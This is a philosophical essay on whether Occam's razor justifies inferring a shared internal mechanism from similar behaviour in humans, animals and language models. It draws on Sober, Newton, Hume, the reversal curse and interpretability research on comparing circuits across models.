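# Does Occam's Razor Favour a Shared Mechanism When Humans, Animals and Language Models Behave Alike?

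## The inference from shared behaviour to a shared mechanism

Occam's razor, named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is the principle that one should prefer the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the same observations. Humans, some animals and, more recently, language models sometimes behave alike. Some writers conclude that the same internal mechanism produces the behaviour in each, because one mechanism is a simpler explanation than two or three. This step from shared behaviour to a shared mechanism is the shared-mechanism inference.

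Comparing quantities is a simple case. When people judge which of two groups of dots is larger, without time to count, they make more errors as the ratio between the groups gets closer to one, so eighteen against twenty is harder than ten against twenty. Cantlon and Brannon (2007), in *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students*, found this dependence on ratio in both monkeys and students. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found it in two of three small language models that compared quantities written in words.

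Psychologists usually explain this pattern in humans by an "approximate number system", in which the brain represents each quantity as a noisy magnitude and the noise grows in proportion to the quantity. The representations of 10 and 20 therefore overlap about as much as those of 50 and 100, and more overlap means more errors. Cantlon and Brannon take the parallel between species as a sign of an "evolutionarily ancient system" for number. *PriMath* (2026), a study of monkeys choosing between quantities, also names the approximate number system as the main mechanism, largely because the monkeys' success depends on ratio. If this reasoning holds for monkeys, it might also hold for software.

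A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training it receives a stretch of text, mostly written by humans, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next piece more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually train the model further to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers and rewards for answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one piece at a time, often after writing out intermediate reasoning. Developers do not have to write a procedure for comparing two quantities. If the model can compare them, training has produced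 some mechanism for doing so, and researchers have to find out afterwards what it is.

### The argument in steps

Let B be the behaviour, M the mechanism that produces B in humans, and A any other mechanism that could produce B. The inference is as follows.

1. Humans, some animals and some language models show behaviour B.
2. M produces B in humans.
3. The hypothesis that M produces B in all three posits fewer kinds of mechanism than any rival.
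4. Of the hypotheses that fit the observations, the one that posits fewer kinds of mechanism is more probably true.
5. Therefore M is probably present in all three.

Occam's razor is needed only if an alternative mechanism, A, could also produce B. If only M could produce it, the behaviour alone would settle the question. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher of biology Sober (2000) makes the existence of at least one alternative mechanism a condition of the problem. When comparing quantities, a model might instead rely on a bundle of rules of thumb about particular numbers and units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) gives this account of models whose accuracy falls as two quantities get closer together.

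Whether premise 1 is a plain observation depends on how one describes B. Sober points out that one must be able to tell that two individuals share a behaviour without already knowing what produces it in each, since otherwise the premise already contains the conclusion. An observer can count errors at different ratios without any view about number systems. "The monkey estimates the number of dots" is a riskier description, because the word "estimates" may already imply a mechanism.

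Premise 2 is a finding of human psychology, and it can be wrong because humans may have more than one mechanism for what looks like one ability. Transitive inference may be one such ability. It is the step from "Leo is taller than Max" and "Max is taller than Owen" to "Leo is taller than Owen", and pigeons, rats and monkeys all pass tests of it. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, gave 40 people two versions of such a test. When people had learned an ordering beforehand, they did better on pairs that were far apart in it, but when the items were new and the relations were shown on the screen, they did worse on distant pairs and took longer.

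The paper attributes the first result to a stored ranking, in which distant items are easier to tell apart, and the second to reasoning link by link, where each extra link adds a chance of error. Of 18 language models, 15 showed the same reversal. So a writer who extends "the human mechanism" for transitive inference to a pigeon or a model has to say which of the two mechanisms they mean, and the fact that humans, pigeons and models all succeed at the task does not help them choose.

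Premise 3 is a matter of counting. The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which states the razor itself and is the premise writers most often leave unargued. The same wording can also be used to make quite different claims. Kessler, in *The Parsimony Argument* (December 2025), substitutes consciousness for M and extends it to language models.

### Five assignments and two questions

If humans use mechanism M, there are five ways to assign mechanisms to an animal and a language model. The table counts the different mechanisms in each assignment, including M. The probabilities in the last column are invented to show how the argument works.

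| Animal | Language model | Kinds of mechanism | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 1 | 0.30 |
| M | A | 2 | 0.25 |
| A | M | 2 | 0.14 |
| A | A | 2 | 0.19 |
| A | a third mechanism | 3 | 0.12 |

Premise 3 holds, because only the assignment of M to everything requires just one kind of mechanism. But three assignments tie at two kinds: humans share their number system with monkeys but not with the software, humans share it with the software but not with monkeys, or monkeys and the software share a mechanism that humans lack. Few biologists would think these three equally plausible, because they would consider how monkeys and language models came to have their abilities, which a count of kinds leaves out.

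The invented probabilities respect premise 4, since every assignment with fewer kinds is more probable than every assignment with more. M in all three is the most probable of the five assignments, but its probability is only 0.30, so it is more likely false than true. The argument as it stands is therefore not valid, because all four premises can be true while the conclusion is false. An assignment can be more probable than each of its four rivals and still be much less probable than the four combined.

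"Do they all share a mechanism?" combines two questions, whether the animal has M and whether the language model does. Using the same numbers, the probability that the animal has M is the sum of the two rows in which it does, 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The probability that the language model has M is 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44. Someone with these opinions should think that the monkey probably has the human mechanism and that the model probably does not. That combination is reasonable because the grounds for attributing M to each are different. Monkeys and humans have common ancestors, whereas a language model has none but has learned from what humans wrote.

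Sober thinks that shared ancestry can justify extending a mental state from humans to other animals, but that extending it to computers is arguably unjustified, because people have built them to produce certain behaviours. His examples in 2000 were playing competent chess and passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. He did not discuss machines that acquire their behaviour from human text, so his conclusion about computers does not automatically apply to language models.

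### Raising a probability and making something probable

Sober also distinguishes two things one might want to know about a single animal or a single model. The absolute question is whether M is there rather than some alternative. Put in terms of probability, it asks whether M is more probable than not. The incremental question is whether the human case makes any difference: does the fact that humans have M raise the probability that the other entity has it, above whatever its own behaviour already suggests? In symbols, for an animal that shows B:

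- incremental: Pr(animal has M, given that humans have M) > Pr(animal has M)
- absolute: Pr(animal has M, given that humans have M) > 1/2

Answering yes to the incremental question doesn't settle the absolute one. Suppose the human finding is three times as probable if the animal has M as if the animal has A. Learning of the finding then triples the odds on M. If the probability of M was 40 per cent, the odds rise from 2 to 3 up to 2 to 1, and M ends at about 67 per cent. If it was 5 per cent, the odds rise from 1 to 19 up to 3 to 19, and M ends at about 14 per cent. The human finding is equally strong evidence in both cases, but M ends up probable only in the first.

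The factor of three needs justifying, because it might well be one, in which case the human finding changes nothing. An old objection to inferring other minds from one's own is that a single case is too small a sample, and the objection applies equally to a single species. Sober answers it with an example of two urns of coloured balls. Even one draw from the first urn can be informative about the second if their contents are correlated, whereas a thousand draws are useless if the contents are independent.

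He concludes that my having M when I do B is, by itself, no reason to think that you have M when you do B. It becomes a reason only when combined with some assumption about what connects us.

This reveals a gap in the numbered argument, because none of its premises involves a connection between humans, animals and language models. The first two premises concern a shared behaviour and a human mechanism, the third concerns the number of kinds of mechanism, and the fourth is that an explanation with fewer kinds is more likely to be true. If fewer kinds are more probable in this case, something about the world must make them so, and anyone defending the inference needs to explain what that is. For any pair of entities, there may be a good explanation, a weak one or none.

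Where there is none, the absolute question stays open, but the human case does not help to answer it. Researchers have to study the animal or the model in its own right, as they would if humans did not show the behaviour at all. Sober makes the same point about creatures on other planets that share no ancestor with life on Earth. We could still have grounds to attribute mental states to them, but our own case would not be one of them.

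### Newton's rule and Hume's test

The best-known general statement of the inference is in Newton's *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, which opens its third book with rules of reasoning. Rule I is to admit no more causes than are both true and sufficient to explain the appearances. Newton presents Rule II as a consequence of Rule I. It is that we must, "as far as possible, assign the same causes" to the same natural effects. His first example is respiration in a man and in a beast. The others are stones that fall in Europe and in America, the light of a kitchen fire and of the sun, and the reflection of light on the earth and on the planets.

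Biener explains in *Newton's Regulae Philosophandi* that the rules allowed Newton to infer a single universal cause, gravity, from the forces at work in a limited range of phenomena. Biener also argues that the rules rest on the conviction that God made nature simple and orderly. This conviction gives Newton a reason to think that fewer causes are likelier, and anyone who borrows the rules without the theology needs a different reason.

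Newton also grew more careful about the wording. In the first edition of 1687, the rule was still a "hypothesis", and effects of the same kind had to have the same causes. *Rule II*, a comparison of the versions, records that in the 1710s he tried out an exception for cases where the phenomena show that the causes differ, then crossed it out in favour of "so far as possible". That phrase appears in the third edition of 1726. In this form, the rule is a default that evidence of a difference can override.

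Newton's own examples show why he was wise to hedge. Stones fall for the same reason in Europe and America. A kitchen fire and the sun both shine because they are hot, but the fire gets its heat from burning fuel and the sun from nuclear fusion, which nobody in Newton's day could have known. The rule therefore holds for their light if the cause is taken to be heat, but fails if the cause is traced back to the source of that heat.

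David Hume applied the same idea to minds. In "Of the reason of animals", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he starts from the observation that animals, like people, act in ways that preserve them, bring them pleasure and spare them pain. He infers from these similar outward actions that what goes on inside is also similar, and from that that the causes are similar too. He concludes that when someone proposes a hypothesis to explain a mental operation that people and animals share, "we must apply the same hypothesis to both".

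Hume uses this demand to reject overly clever theories of the human mind, not to raise the status of animals. He complains that philosophers explain ordinary thinking by a subtlety beyond animals, children and most adults. He explains it by custom instead. A dog expects a beating when it hears a certain tone in its master's voice, because the two have gone together before. If the beating follows a different sign for a while, the dog will draw a different conclusion. Hume holds that human reasoning from experience works in the same way.

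The numbered argument takes M as known in humans and extends it to others. Hume instead uses the animals to limit what M could be, so the shared mechanism turns out simpler than the human one had seemed. A preference for a single mechanism doesn't settle whether that mechanism is sophisticated. Someone convinced that humans, dogs and language models all do the same thing when they predict what comes next could conclude that the models reason, or that much human reasoning is habit.

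Hume made the claim at two strengths. In the *Treatise* he answered the absolute question with complete confidence, holding that the first action of the first animal one happened to choose would give an "incontestable argument" that beasts have thought and reason. In his later *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* he made an incremental claim that is much easier to defend. He wrote that a theory of the human understanding gains "additional authority" if the same theory is needed to explain the same phenomena in other animals.

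## What counts as the same behaviour and the same mechanism

Psychologists can describe a monkey touching a screen, a student pressing a key and a language model printing a word as all choosing the larger quantity, even though the three share no movement. Sober allows this, since he does not require two individuals to make the same muscular movements to show the same behaviour. The description can avoid naming a mechanism by recording only which options the subject had, which one it chose, and how often it made errors under each condition.

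Such a description can be brief or detailed, and a brief one makes premise 1 much easier to satisfy. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, repeat an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford, in which two students get the same mark on an exam, one because she understood the material and the other because he cheated. Their marks would probably differ on a second exam where he had nobody to copy from.

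### Scores that match for different reasons

Kodner and colleagues found a similar weakness in a popular test of grammar for language models. The test consists of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Some pairs are meant to test whether the verb agrees with its subject when another noun stands in between, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." But two thirds of these pairs have no noun in between, and in the rest the subject is always the leftmost noun. A model that followed the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" would get every pair right without representing the structure of the sentence. Kodner and colleagues argue that a perfect score would therefore fit either explanation, the rule or a representation of structure, though they do not claim that any particular model follows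 the rule.

Researchers can often separate the explanations by looking beyond the score, for example by testing new cases or altering the input. Image classifiers that seemed to detect skin cancer were responding to rulers and surgical ink in the photographs of cancerous skin, so they could fail on a photograph without a ruler. Kodner and colleagues describe models that got 65.7 per cent of multiple-choice questions about pictures right, where guessing would get 25 per cent. When researchers removed the picture and the question and left only the four answers, the models still got 52.9 per cent right. Most of their success came from regularities in the answers, whereas a person given only the answers would presumably do little better than guess.

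Errors are also evidence about the mechanism. Children often put a regular ending on an irregular verb and say "feeled" for "felt". In studies of English, German and Spanish, such errors make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce. The opposite error, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", is far rarer, at about 0.2 per cent in English. Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks trained on such verbs had become very accurate by 2023 but still did not reproduce this imbalance, though they allow that a network with a new design might. If one did, that would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than high accuracy alone, because there are more ways to reach high accuracy than to reach it while making the same mistakes as children.

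Even a shared pattern of errors can have different causes. For example, some language models show the human pattern of errors when comparing quantities, but they seem to produce it by using rules of thumb.

### What a match can establish

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the logic of such comparisons formally. Let P be the claim that a model's behaviour or internal activity correlates with human data, and Q the claim that the model does what humans do. They find that researchers often argue as follows:

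- P → Q (if the model correlates with human data, it does what humans do)
- P (the model correlates with human data)
- therefore Q

The form is valid, but Guest and Martin reject the first premise. They think scientists can defend only the converse, Q → P: if a model does what humans do, it should correlate with human data. Q doesn't follow from Q → P and P, and inferring it is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

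They add that researchers do not treat P → Q as true when it is inconvenient. If it were true, any model that failed to do what humans do would also have to fail to correlate with human data. But an image classifier may label an obvious panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person would notice, and researchers do not then withdraw the earlier correlations. They usually say that the network needs different training. They therefore count successes as evidence for a shared mechanism without counting failures as evidence against it.

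This objection defeats the shared-mechanism inference if the inference is meant as a proof. But premise 4 concerns what is more probable, and Guest and Martin note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. If Q → P holds, observing P raises the probability of Q, unless P was certain to occur anyway. The size of the increase depends on how often the alternative mechanism would produce the same match. If M would always produce the match, observing it multiplies the odds on M by only 10/9 when A would produce it nine times in ten, but by 20 when A would produce it once in twenty. A test that can be passed with the rule "agree with the leftmost noun" is like the first case, which is why a detailed description of the behaviour makes the inference stronger.

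Guest and Martin also worry about picking the best available explanation, because all the available ones may be poor. They suspect that this may be true of research comparing brains with neural networks.

The same gap appears when people reason from models to humans. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) describes the idea that if language models can talk like people, perhaps people think like language models. Capraro accepts that humans also predict and recombine learned patterns, but calls it a bias to treat similar language as sufficient evidence of similar cognition. Hume faces the same challenge when he explains human thought by a mechanism simple enough for a dog. He needs evidence that this mechanism is at work in people, as well as evidence that it could produce their behaviour.

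### Three levels of description

"Mechanism" can refer to several things. Writing about vision around 1980, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe any system that processes information. The first is the task, which covers what the system works out and why that is the right thing to work out. The second is the procedure, which covers how the system represents its inputs and what steps it takes to get from them to an answer. The third is the physical parts that carry out those steps.

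In the case of addition, for example, the task is to find the sum of two numbers. One procedure is to add column by column and carry, and another is to count up from the first number. The physical parts might be a child's neurons, the gears of an old cash register or a calculator's transistors.

Different procedures can accomplish the same task, and different kinds of physical parts can carry out the same procedure. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Hilary Putnam used it in the 1960s to argue that a state such as hunger is unlikely to be a single kind of brain state, because mammals, reptiles and molluscs can presumably all be hungry despite having very different brains. A difference in physical parts therefore does not by itself show whether two systems use the same procedure.

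Guest and Martin use a simpler division between what a system does, which they call its functional role, and the mechanism by which a physical system does it. They also show that what counts as the procedure depends on the level of detail. Modern computer chips run some instructions early, based on a prediction of what the program will need next, so the steps on the chip may differ from the steps in the program. A programmer and a chip designer can therefore describe what the computer is doing differently and both be correct.

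### Two clocks and two pairs of wings

Guest and Martin imagine two mantelpiece clocks, one clockwork and one digital, that look identical from outside. Kodner and colleagues apply the shared-mechanism inference to them by asking whether someone who knows that one clock is digital should conclude that the other is too. They say no, and they are right at the level of physical parts, because one clock may contain a spring and gears and the other a quartz crystal and a chip. At the level of the task, however, the clocks are the same, because both show the time of day.

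At the level of procedure, a clockwork clock and a digital clock can be described coarsely as doing the same thing, which is counting a regular beat and converting the count into hours and minutes. The clockwork clock has a part that swings at a steady rate and gears that count the swings. The digital clock has a crystal that vibrates at a steady rate and a circuit that counts the vibrations. A finer description, covering how each one counts, would distinguish the two clocks. The coarse description still excludes a sundial, which shows the time without counting anything.

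Flight is a similar case. Kodner and colleagues point out that the fact that jets burn jet fuel is no reason to conclude that birds do. Their point holds for propulsion, but staying in the air also requires lift. The wings of a gliding bird and of an aeroplane both push air downwards as they move forward, and the air pushes the wings up. A hot-air balloon stays up because it weighs less than the air it displaces. So a bird and an aeroplane share a mechanism for lift but not for thrust, and whether they fly in the same way depends on which of the two is meant.

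### A dilemma for the inference

Someone who says that humans, monkeys and language models share a mechanism for comparing quantities has to choose the level at which to describe it. If they choose the level of the task, M is whatever enables a subject to tell the larger quantity from the smaller, and every subject that can do this has M by definition. The conclusion then adds little to premise 1, and there is no alternative A for Occam's razor to exclude.

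Suppose instead that they choose the physical parts, so that M is a particular arrangement of neurons. A language model runs on computer chips, not neurons, so the conclusion is false of language models, however simple it is. The conclusion can be both informative and true of all three only at the level of procedure. At that level, M might be the approximate number system and A might be a collection of rules of thumb.

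A defender of the inference could reply that a coarse mechanism, only a little more specific than the task, may still be worth knowing about. The clocks support this reply. If you stop a clockwork clock for an hour and start it again, it will remain an hour slow. Someone who understood that it works by counting a beat could predict the same of a digital clock without knowing what was inside it. A sundial covered for an hour, by contrast, is right again as soon as it is uncovered. Similarly, someone who had studied only aeroplanes could predict that a gliding bird, unlike a balloon, will lose lift if it moves too slowly through the air.

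A coarse description of a mechanism can still be useful if it predicts something beyond the behaviour it was meant to explain. Guest and Martin discuss a description that does not, the claim that brains and deep neural networks both apply a "nonlinear transformation" to their inputs. This is true of everything a brain does, so it gives no reason to expect one experimental result rather than another.

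The reply limits what one can conclude from a shared mechanism. Guest and Martin offer a deliberately bad argument: clockwork clocks show the time and need winding, digital clocks also show the time, and therefore digital clocks need winding. Both kinds of clock count a beat, so whatever follows from counting a beat, such as running slow when the beat is slow, applies to both. Clockwork clocks need winding because they have a spring, which digital clocks lack. Even if a model shares some coarse procedure with people, Kessler's argument about consciousness still requires a reason to think that consciousness follows from the procedure, as running slow does, and not from the physical details, as the need for winding does.

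### The reversal curse

Memory for facts is a case where a small change to the question made an apparent similarity disappear. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further training on invented facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When given a description from the training data, the model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time, but when given the name, it produced the right description only 0.1 per cent of the time. Other facts in the training text put the name first. When given the descriptions for those, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, and neither did training on other facts in both orders.

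Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it could name a parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from.

The models did much better when the fact was in the prompt, where they could reverse it without difficulty. Language models therefore seem to use different procedures for facts in the prompt and facts stored in their weights, much as people seem to have two procedures for transitive inference. A test that used only facts in the prompt would not have shown this difference.

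The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* says the reversal curse suggests "a pretty different mechanism for knowledge storage" from the human one. That seems reasonable, but the comparison also needs evidence about humans. Berglund and colleagues assume that a person who learns a fact of the form "A is B" can use it in both directions, and they leave open whether human memory has a similar weakness. It might, since most people find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

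The test also has to use facts that can be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping the two terms does not always give a valid inverse. "A whale is a mammal" does not support "a mammal is a whale", so a model that does not make that swap has not made an error.

Later work shows that the curse depends on how developers train a model. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which had a different training objective, got about 80 per cent on a reversal task where the more conventional Llama got 0. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (February 2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues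 raised the score of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data. They dispute the common view that the failure is an inherent limit of models that predict the next word.

Without such measures the failure persists, at least in small models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) report in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that a version of Google's Gemma 3 with four billion weights still had near-zero accuracy after standard training. This result does not show how the largest current assistants would perform.

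Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked what happens inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. They hid some of the words in each fact and trained models to fill them in. After this training on facts about fictional celebrities, Gemma answered 45 per cent of reversed questions correctly, and BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once, answered 86.4 per cent correctly. If the training never required a model to fill in the item that came first in the original fact, accuracy went back to zero.

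Coda-Forno and colleagues think the models they studied, which could answer in both directions, had probably learned each fact as two separate entries. If a model used a single entry for both directions, its internal activity for a fact and for the reverse of that fact should be more alike than its activity for unrelated facts. The researchers found little sign of this. The forward and reverse versions stayed far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from steps to other facts. The classifier could detect only linear relations, so a more complicated link between the entries remains possible.

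The two kinds of training had also organised the entries differently. Both models still scored almost perfectly on the invented facts of the simplest test. Someone who saw only those scores would have had good reason, on grounds of parsimony, to credit both models with the same mechanism, but would probably have been wrong.

### When two models contain the same circuit

To settle such cases by looking inside a system, researchers need a standard for calling two internal mechanisms the same. They lack an agreed one even for language models of the same design. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives the example of attention heads, components that determine, for each piece of text, which earlier pieces the model draws information from. A researcher might find that the second head in a model's fourth layer does a certain job.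 If the same model were trained again from different random starting weights, the researcher would have no reason to expect the second head to do that job, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

Trott proposes five respects in which circuits, meaning groups of components that do a job together, could correspond across models:

- they perform the same function
- they appear at a similar stage of training
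- they sit at a similar depth in the network
- they connect to other components in a similar way
- they occupy a similar region in the mathematical space of possible weights

He tested two of these, timing and depth, on very simple heads that attend to the immediately preceding piece of text. He looked for these heads in small Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random starting points for each size. The timing was very regular. The heads emerged after about a thousand training steps, and the amount of training alone accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the most specialised head attended to the previous piece. Their depth varied much more, especially between models of different sizes. So even though these models shared a design and training data, whether they had "the same" mechanism depended partly on whether one compared timing or depth.

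The measurements also did not show what function the heads served. Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that establishing a function requires an intervention, such as disabling the component in each model and checking whether the behaviour changes in the same way.

Comparing a language model with a brain is harder still, because the brain has no obvious counterpart to a layer number or a position among possible weights. Function and connections are more promising grounds for comparison. Function alone, however, brings back the first half of the dilemma on a smaller scale, since two parts can do the same small job by different means. Connections add information about how the job is done. An induction circuit, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current piece of text and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. One head keeps track of preceding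 pieces, and another uses this information to find the match. Two models with this arrangement share a sequence of steps as well as a result.

A claim that people and language models share a procedure for comparing quantities would need the same kind of detail. The claim might be that both first convert "two kilometres" and "900 metres" into magnitudes on a common scale and then compare the magnitudes. Researchers could look for each step separately, and they might find that a model compares magnitudes but uses rules about particular units in place of the conversion.

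## What Occam's razor counts and when it is evidence

William of Ockham wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The more familiar wording, that one should not multiply entities beyond necessity, has only a tenuous connection to him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*. Neither wording mentions probability, but premises 3 and 4 of the shared-mechanism inference treat the small number of mechanisms in a hypothesis as a reason to think it true.

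John Stuart Mill gave a version in 1865 that is easier to apply. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the razor, he saw no point in explaining an event by two things when one of them is enough. If a burst pipe is enough to explain a wet kitchen floor, we don't need to add that rain came in through the window, but that is no reason to think the window was shut.

### Leaving a cause out and ruling it out

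The entry distinguishes two rules that people often confuse. When the data do not require a cause, following the razor of silence means not asserting that cause, while following the razor of denial means asserting that it is absent. Fleig-Goldstein, in seminar notes on Sober's book *Ockham's Razors*, compares this to the difference between agnosticism and atheism.

Saying nothing about a possible cause is easy to justify, because a claim that says less is safer. "The pipe burst" is true whenever "the pipe burst and rain came in" is true, so it cannot be less probable. "The pipe burst and no rain came in" lacks this advantage because it also makes a claim about the rain. The wet floor does little to support that claim, since the pipe would have made the floor wet in any weather, and one would have to check the window to find out whether rain came in.

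Occam's razor can mislead, as a dispute about the distribution of species shows. Darwin and Wallace used migration and natural selection to explain why regions separated by oceans or mountains have different species, and they assumed that the land had not moved. In the 1950s Léon Croizat proposed instead that moving continents and rising mountains had split up populations that once lived together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a good test of the razor, because the older theory posited fewer kinds of thing and was not clearly worse in other ways. Geologists have since established that continents do move. A biologist who had denied this for the sake of simplicity would have been wrong, though it would not have been a mistake to leave moving continents out of the explanation.

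The psychologist B. F. Skinner kept to the razor of silence. He argued that claims about inner states could clarify the relation between a stimulus and a response but could not alter it. If he was right, psychologists can leave inner states out of their theories, but they have no grounds to say that people and animals lack them.

The shared-mechanism inference needs the razor of denial. Any monkey that compares quantities must have some mechanism for doing so, which may be M or some alternative A, but its behaviour doesn't require either one in particular. Someone who follows the razor of silence will therefore say only that the monkey has M or A. To conclude that it has M, one has to deny that it has A, and the same goes for the language model. The razor of silence also doesn't help a critic show that the language model lacks M. If the model's answers don't require M, the critic may decline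 to attribute M to it, but needs a further argument to deny that the model has M.

### Counting kinds and counting instances

That further argument is supposed to come from counting either the kinds of thing in a theory or the individual things. Philosophers call having few kinds "qualitative parsimony" and having few individual things "quantitative parsimony". David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he valued qualitative parsimony but recognised "no presumption whatever" in favour of quantitative parsimony.

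Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, disagrees with Lewis, and his main example is the neutrino. In the 1920s and 1930s, physicists found that when certain radioactive atoms emit an electron, some energy and some spin (a quantity that particles carry in fixed amounts) go missing. They concluded that an undetected particle, the neutrino, was carrying both away. One neutrino with a spin of 1/2 would account for the missing spin, but so would ten neutrinos with a spin of 1/20 each. Both theories add just one new kind of particle, but Nolan thinks physicists were right to assume one neutrino and would have quickly dismissed a theory with seventeen million. He points out that Mill's sort of rule doesn't exclude the larger number, because each of the seventeen million would carry some of the missing energy, so none would be superfluous.

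Nolan left open why a hypothesis with fewer particles should be better. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, suggests that such a hypothesis explains more. If neutrinos had a spin of 1/20, we would expect some experiment to have found a missing spin of 1/20, or of 9/20 when nine escaped together, but none had. Someone who believes in a single neutrino with a spin of 1/2 can explain this by saying that no particles with such small spins exist, while someone who believes in ten neutrinos with a spin of 1/20 each has to add a special law that they always travel in tens. Jansson and Tallant (2016), in *Quantitative parsimony*, offer a separate justification for particular cases, based on probability.

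None of this helps the shared-mechanism inference, because all five ways of assigning mechanisms to an animal and a language model involve three instances of a mechanism, one each in humans, the animal and the language model. The table shows this count alongside the earlier count of kinds and the number of kinds in the world if A already exists somewhere else.

| Animal | Language model | Instances | Kinds among the three | Kinds in the world if A exists elsewhere |
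|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | M | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| M | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A | M | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A | A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A | a third mechanism | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Baker's argument doesn't apply here in any case, because he restricts it to what he calls additive cases, in which several identical things add up to produce one effect. One can replace ten neutrinos with one because the ten together produce a single effect. The monkey's mechanism and the student's mechanism produce separate effects, so one cannot remove the monkey's mechanism and use the student's to explain what the monkey does.

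The inference therefore depends on the count of kinds, and the last column shows how easily that count changes. If A exists nowhere else, attributing it to the language model adds a new kind of thing to the world. If A exists anyway, attributing it to the language model adds no new kind, and the hypothesis that M is in all three no longer requires fewer kinds than its closest rivals. Baker considers a similar change to the neutrino case. He thinks that if physicists had already accepted particles with a spin of 1/2 and others with a spin of 1/20, they would have had a much weaker preference, if any, for one particle of spin 1/2 over ten of spin 1/20.

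Often A does exist elsewhere. If A is a collection of rules of thumb about numbers and units, such rules clearly exist. A shopper who remembers that a kilogram is a bit more than two pounds has one. Even if only the three entities matter, as a defender of the inference could reply, the fact that one kind is fewer than two is not a good reason to expect A in all three. Suppose three houses on a street are warm, and you know that the first has gas heating. Gas in all three would mean one kind of heating instead of two, but electric heating exists, and the other two houses could easily have it. A gas main running under the street would be a good reason to expect gas in all three.

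The count also depends on how one divides things into kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sober's example of psychological egoism, the theory that people ultimately want only their own good. Egoism has fewer kinds of ultimate desire than a theory on which people also want the good of others. But to explain why parents look after their children, it has to add beliefs, such as the belief that looking after them will make the parents happier. Which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts desires or beliefs. Similarly, the number of kinds of mechanism depends on whether one counts procedures or physical parts. A theory with fewer kinds of mechanism may also not be simpler overall, because a single mechanism may be more complicated than either of two simple ones.

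### One cause or three of the same kind

Sober (2022), in *Philosophy in Science*, raises another difficulty for Lewis's view, using an example from evolutionary biology. Biologists ask whether two species have a common ancestor or separate ones. The common-ancestor hypothesis is simpler because it requires one ancestor instead of two, even if the two would be of exactly the same kind. Sober thinks this difference in number is relevant to which hypothesis is true, because a common ancestor can make the similarities between the species more probable.

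Sober's reasoning comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who argued in 1956 that if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Sober notes that quantum mechanics may provide exceptions but considers the principle reasonable for minds. An invented example shows how the principle works.

Suppose two pupils both know that 12 × 12 is 144, and you wonder whether they had the same teacher. Half of all teachers drill their classes on this fact. A pupil knows it with probability 0.9 if drilled and 0.2 if not. Given whether each pupil was drilled, whether one knows the fact is independent of whether the other does.

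- same teacher: 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.425
- different teachers: (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.3025

It is therefore about 1.4 times as likely that both pupils know the fact if they had the same teacher than if they had different teachers. This is weak evidence for a common cause, and it would be weaker if the drill made less difference.

But the pupils may arrive at 144 in different ways. One may remember it, while the other multiplies 12 by 10 and by 2 and adds the results. Evidence that they had the same teacher is evidence of a shared influence in their past, but it leaves open whether they now use the same procedure. Conversely, two pupils who never had a teacher in common may use the same procedure.

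The shared-mechanism inference is about the mechanisms that produce the behaviour now. The number system in a monkey's brain does not cause a student to press a key, so if humans, monkeys and language models all have M, their behaviour has three causes of one kind rather than a single common cause. Reichenbach's principle could support the hypothesis that something in the past influenced all three. Inferring that they share M also requires showing that this influence passed on the mechanism as well as the behaviour. Newton's second rule, to assign the same causes to the same effects, covers both a single common cause and separate causes of one kind, since "the same cause" can mean one event or several events of one kind.

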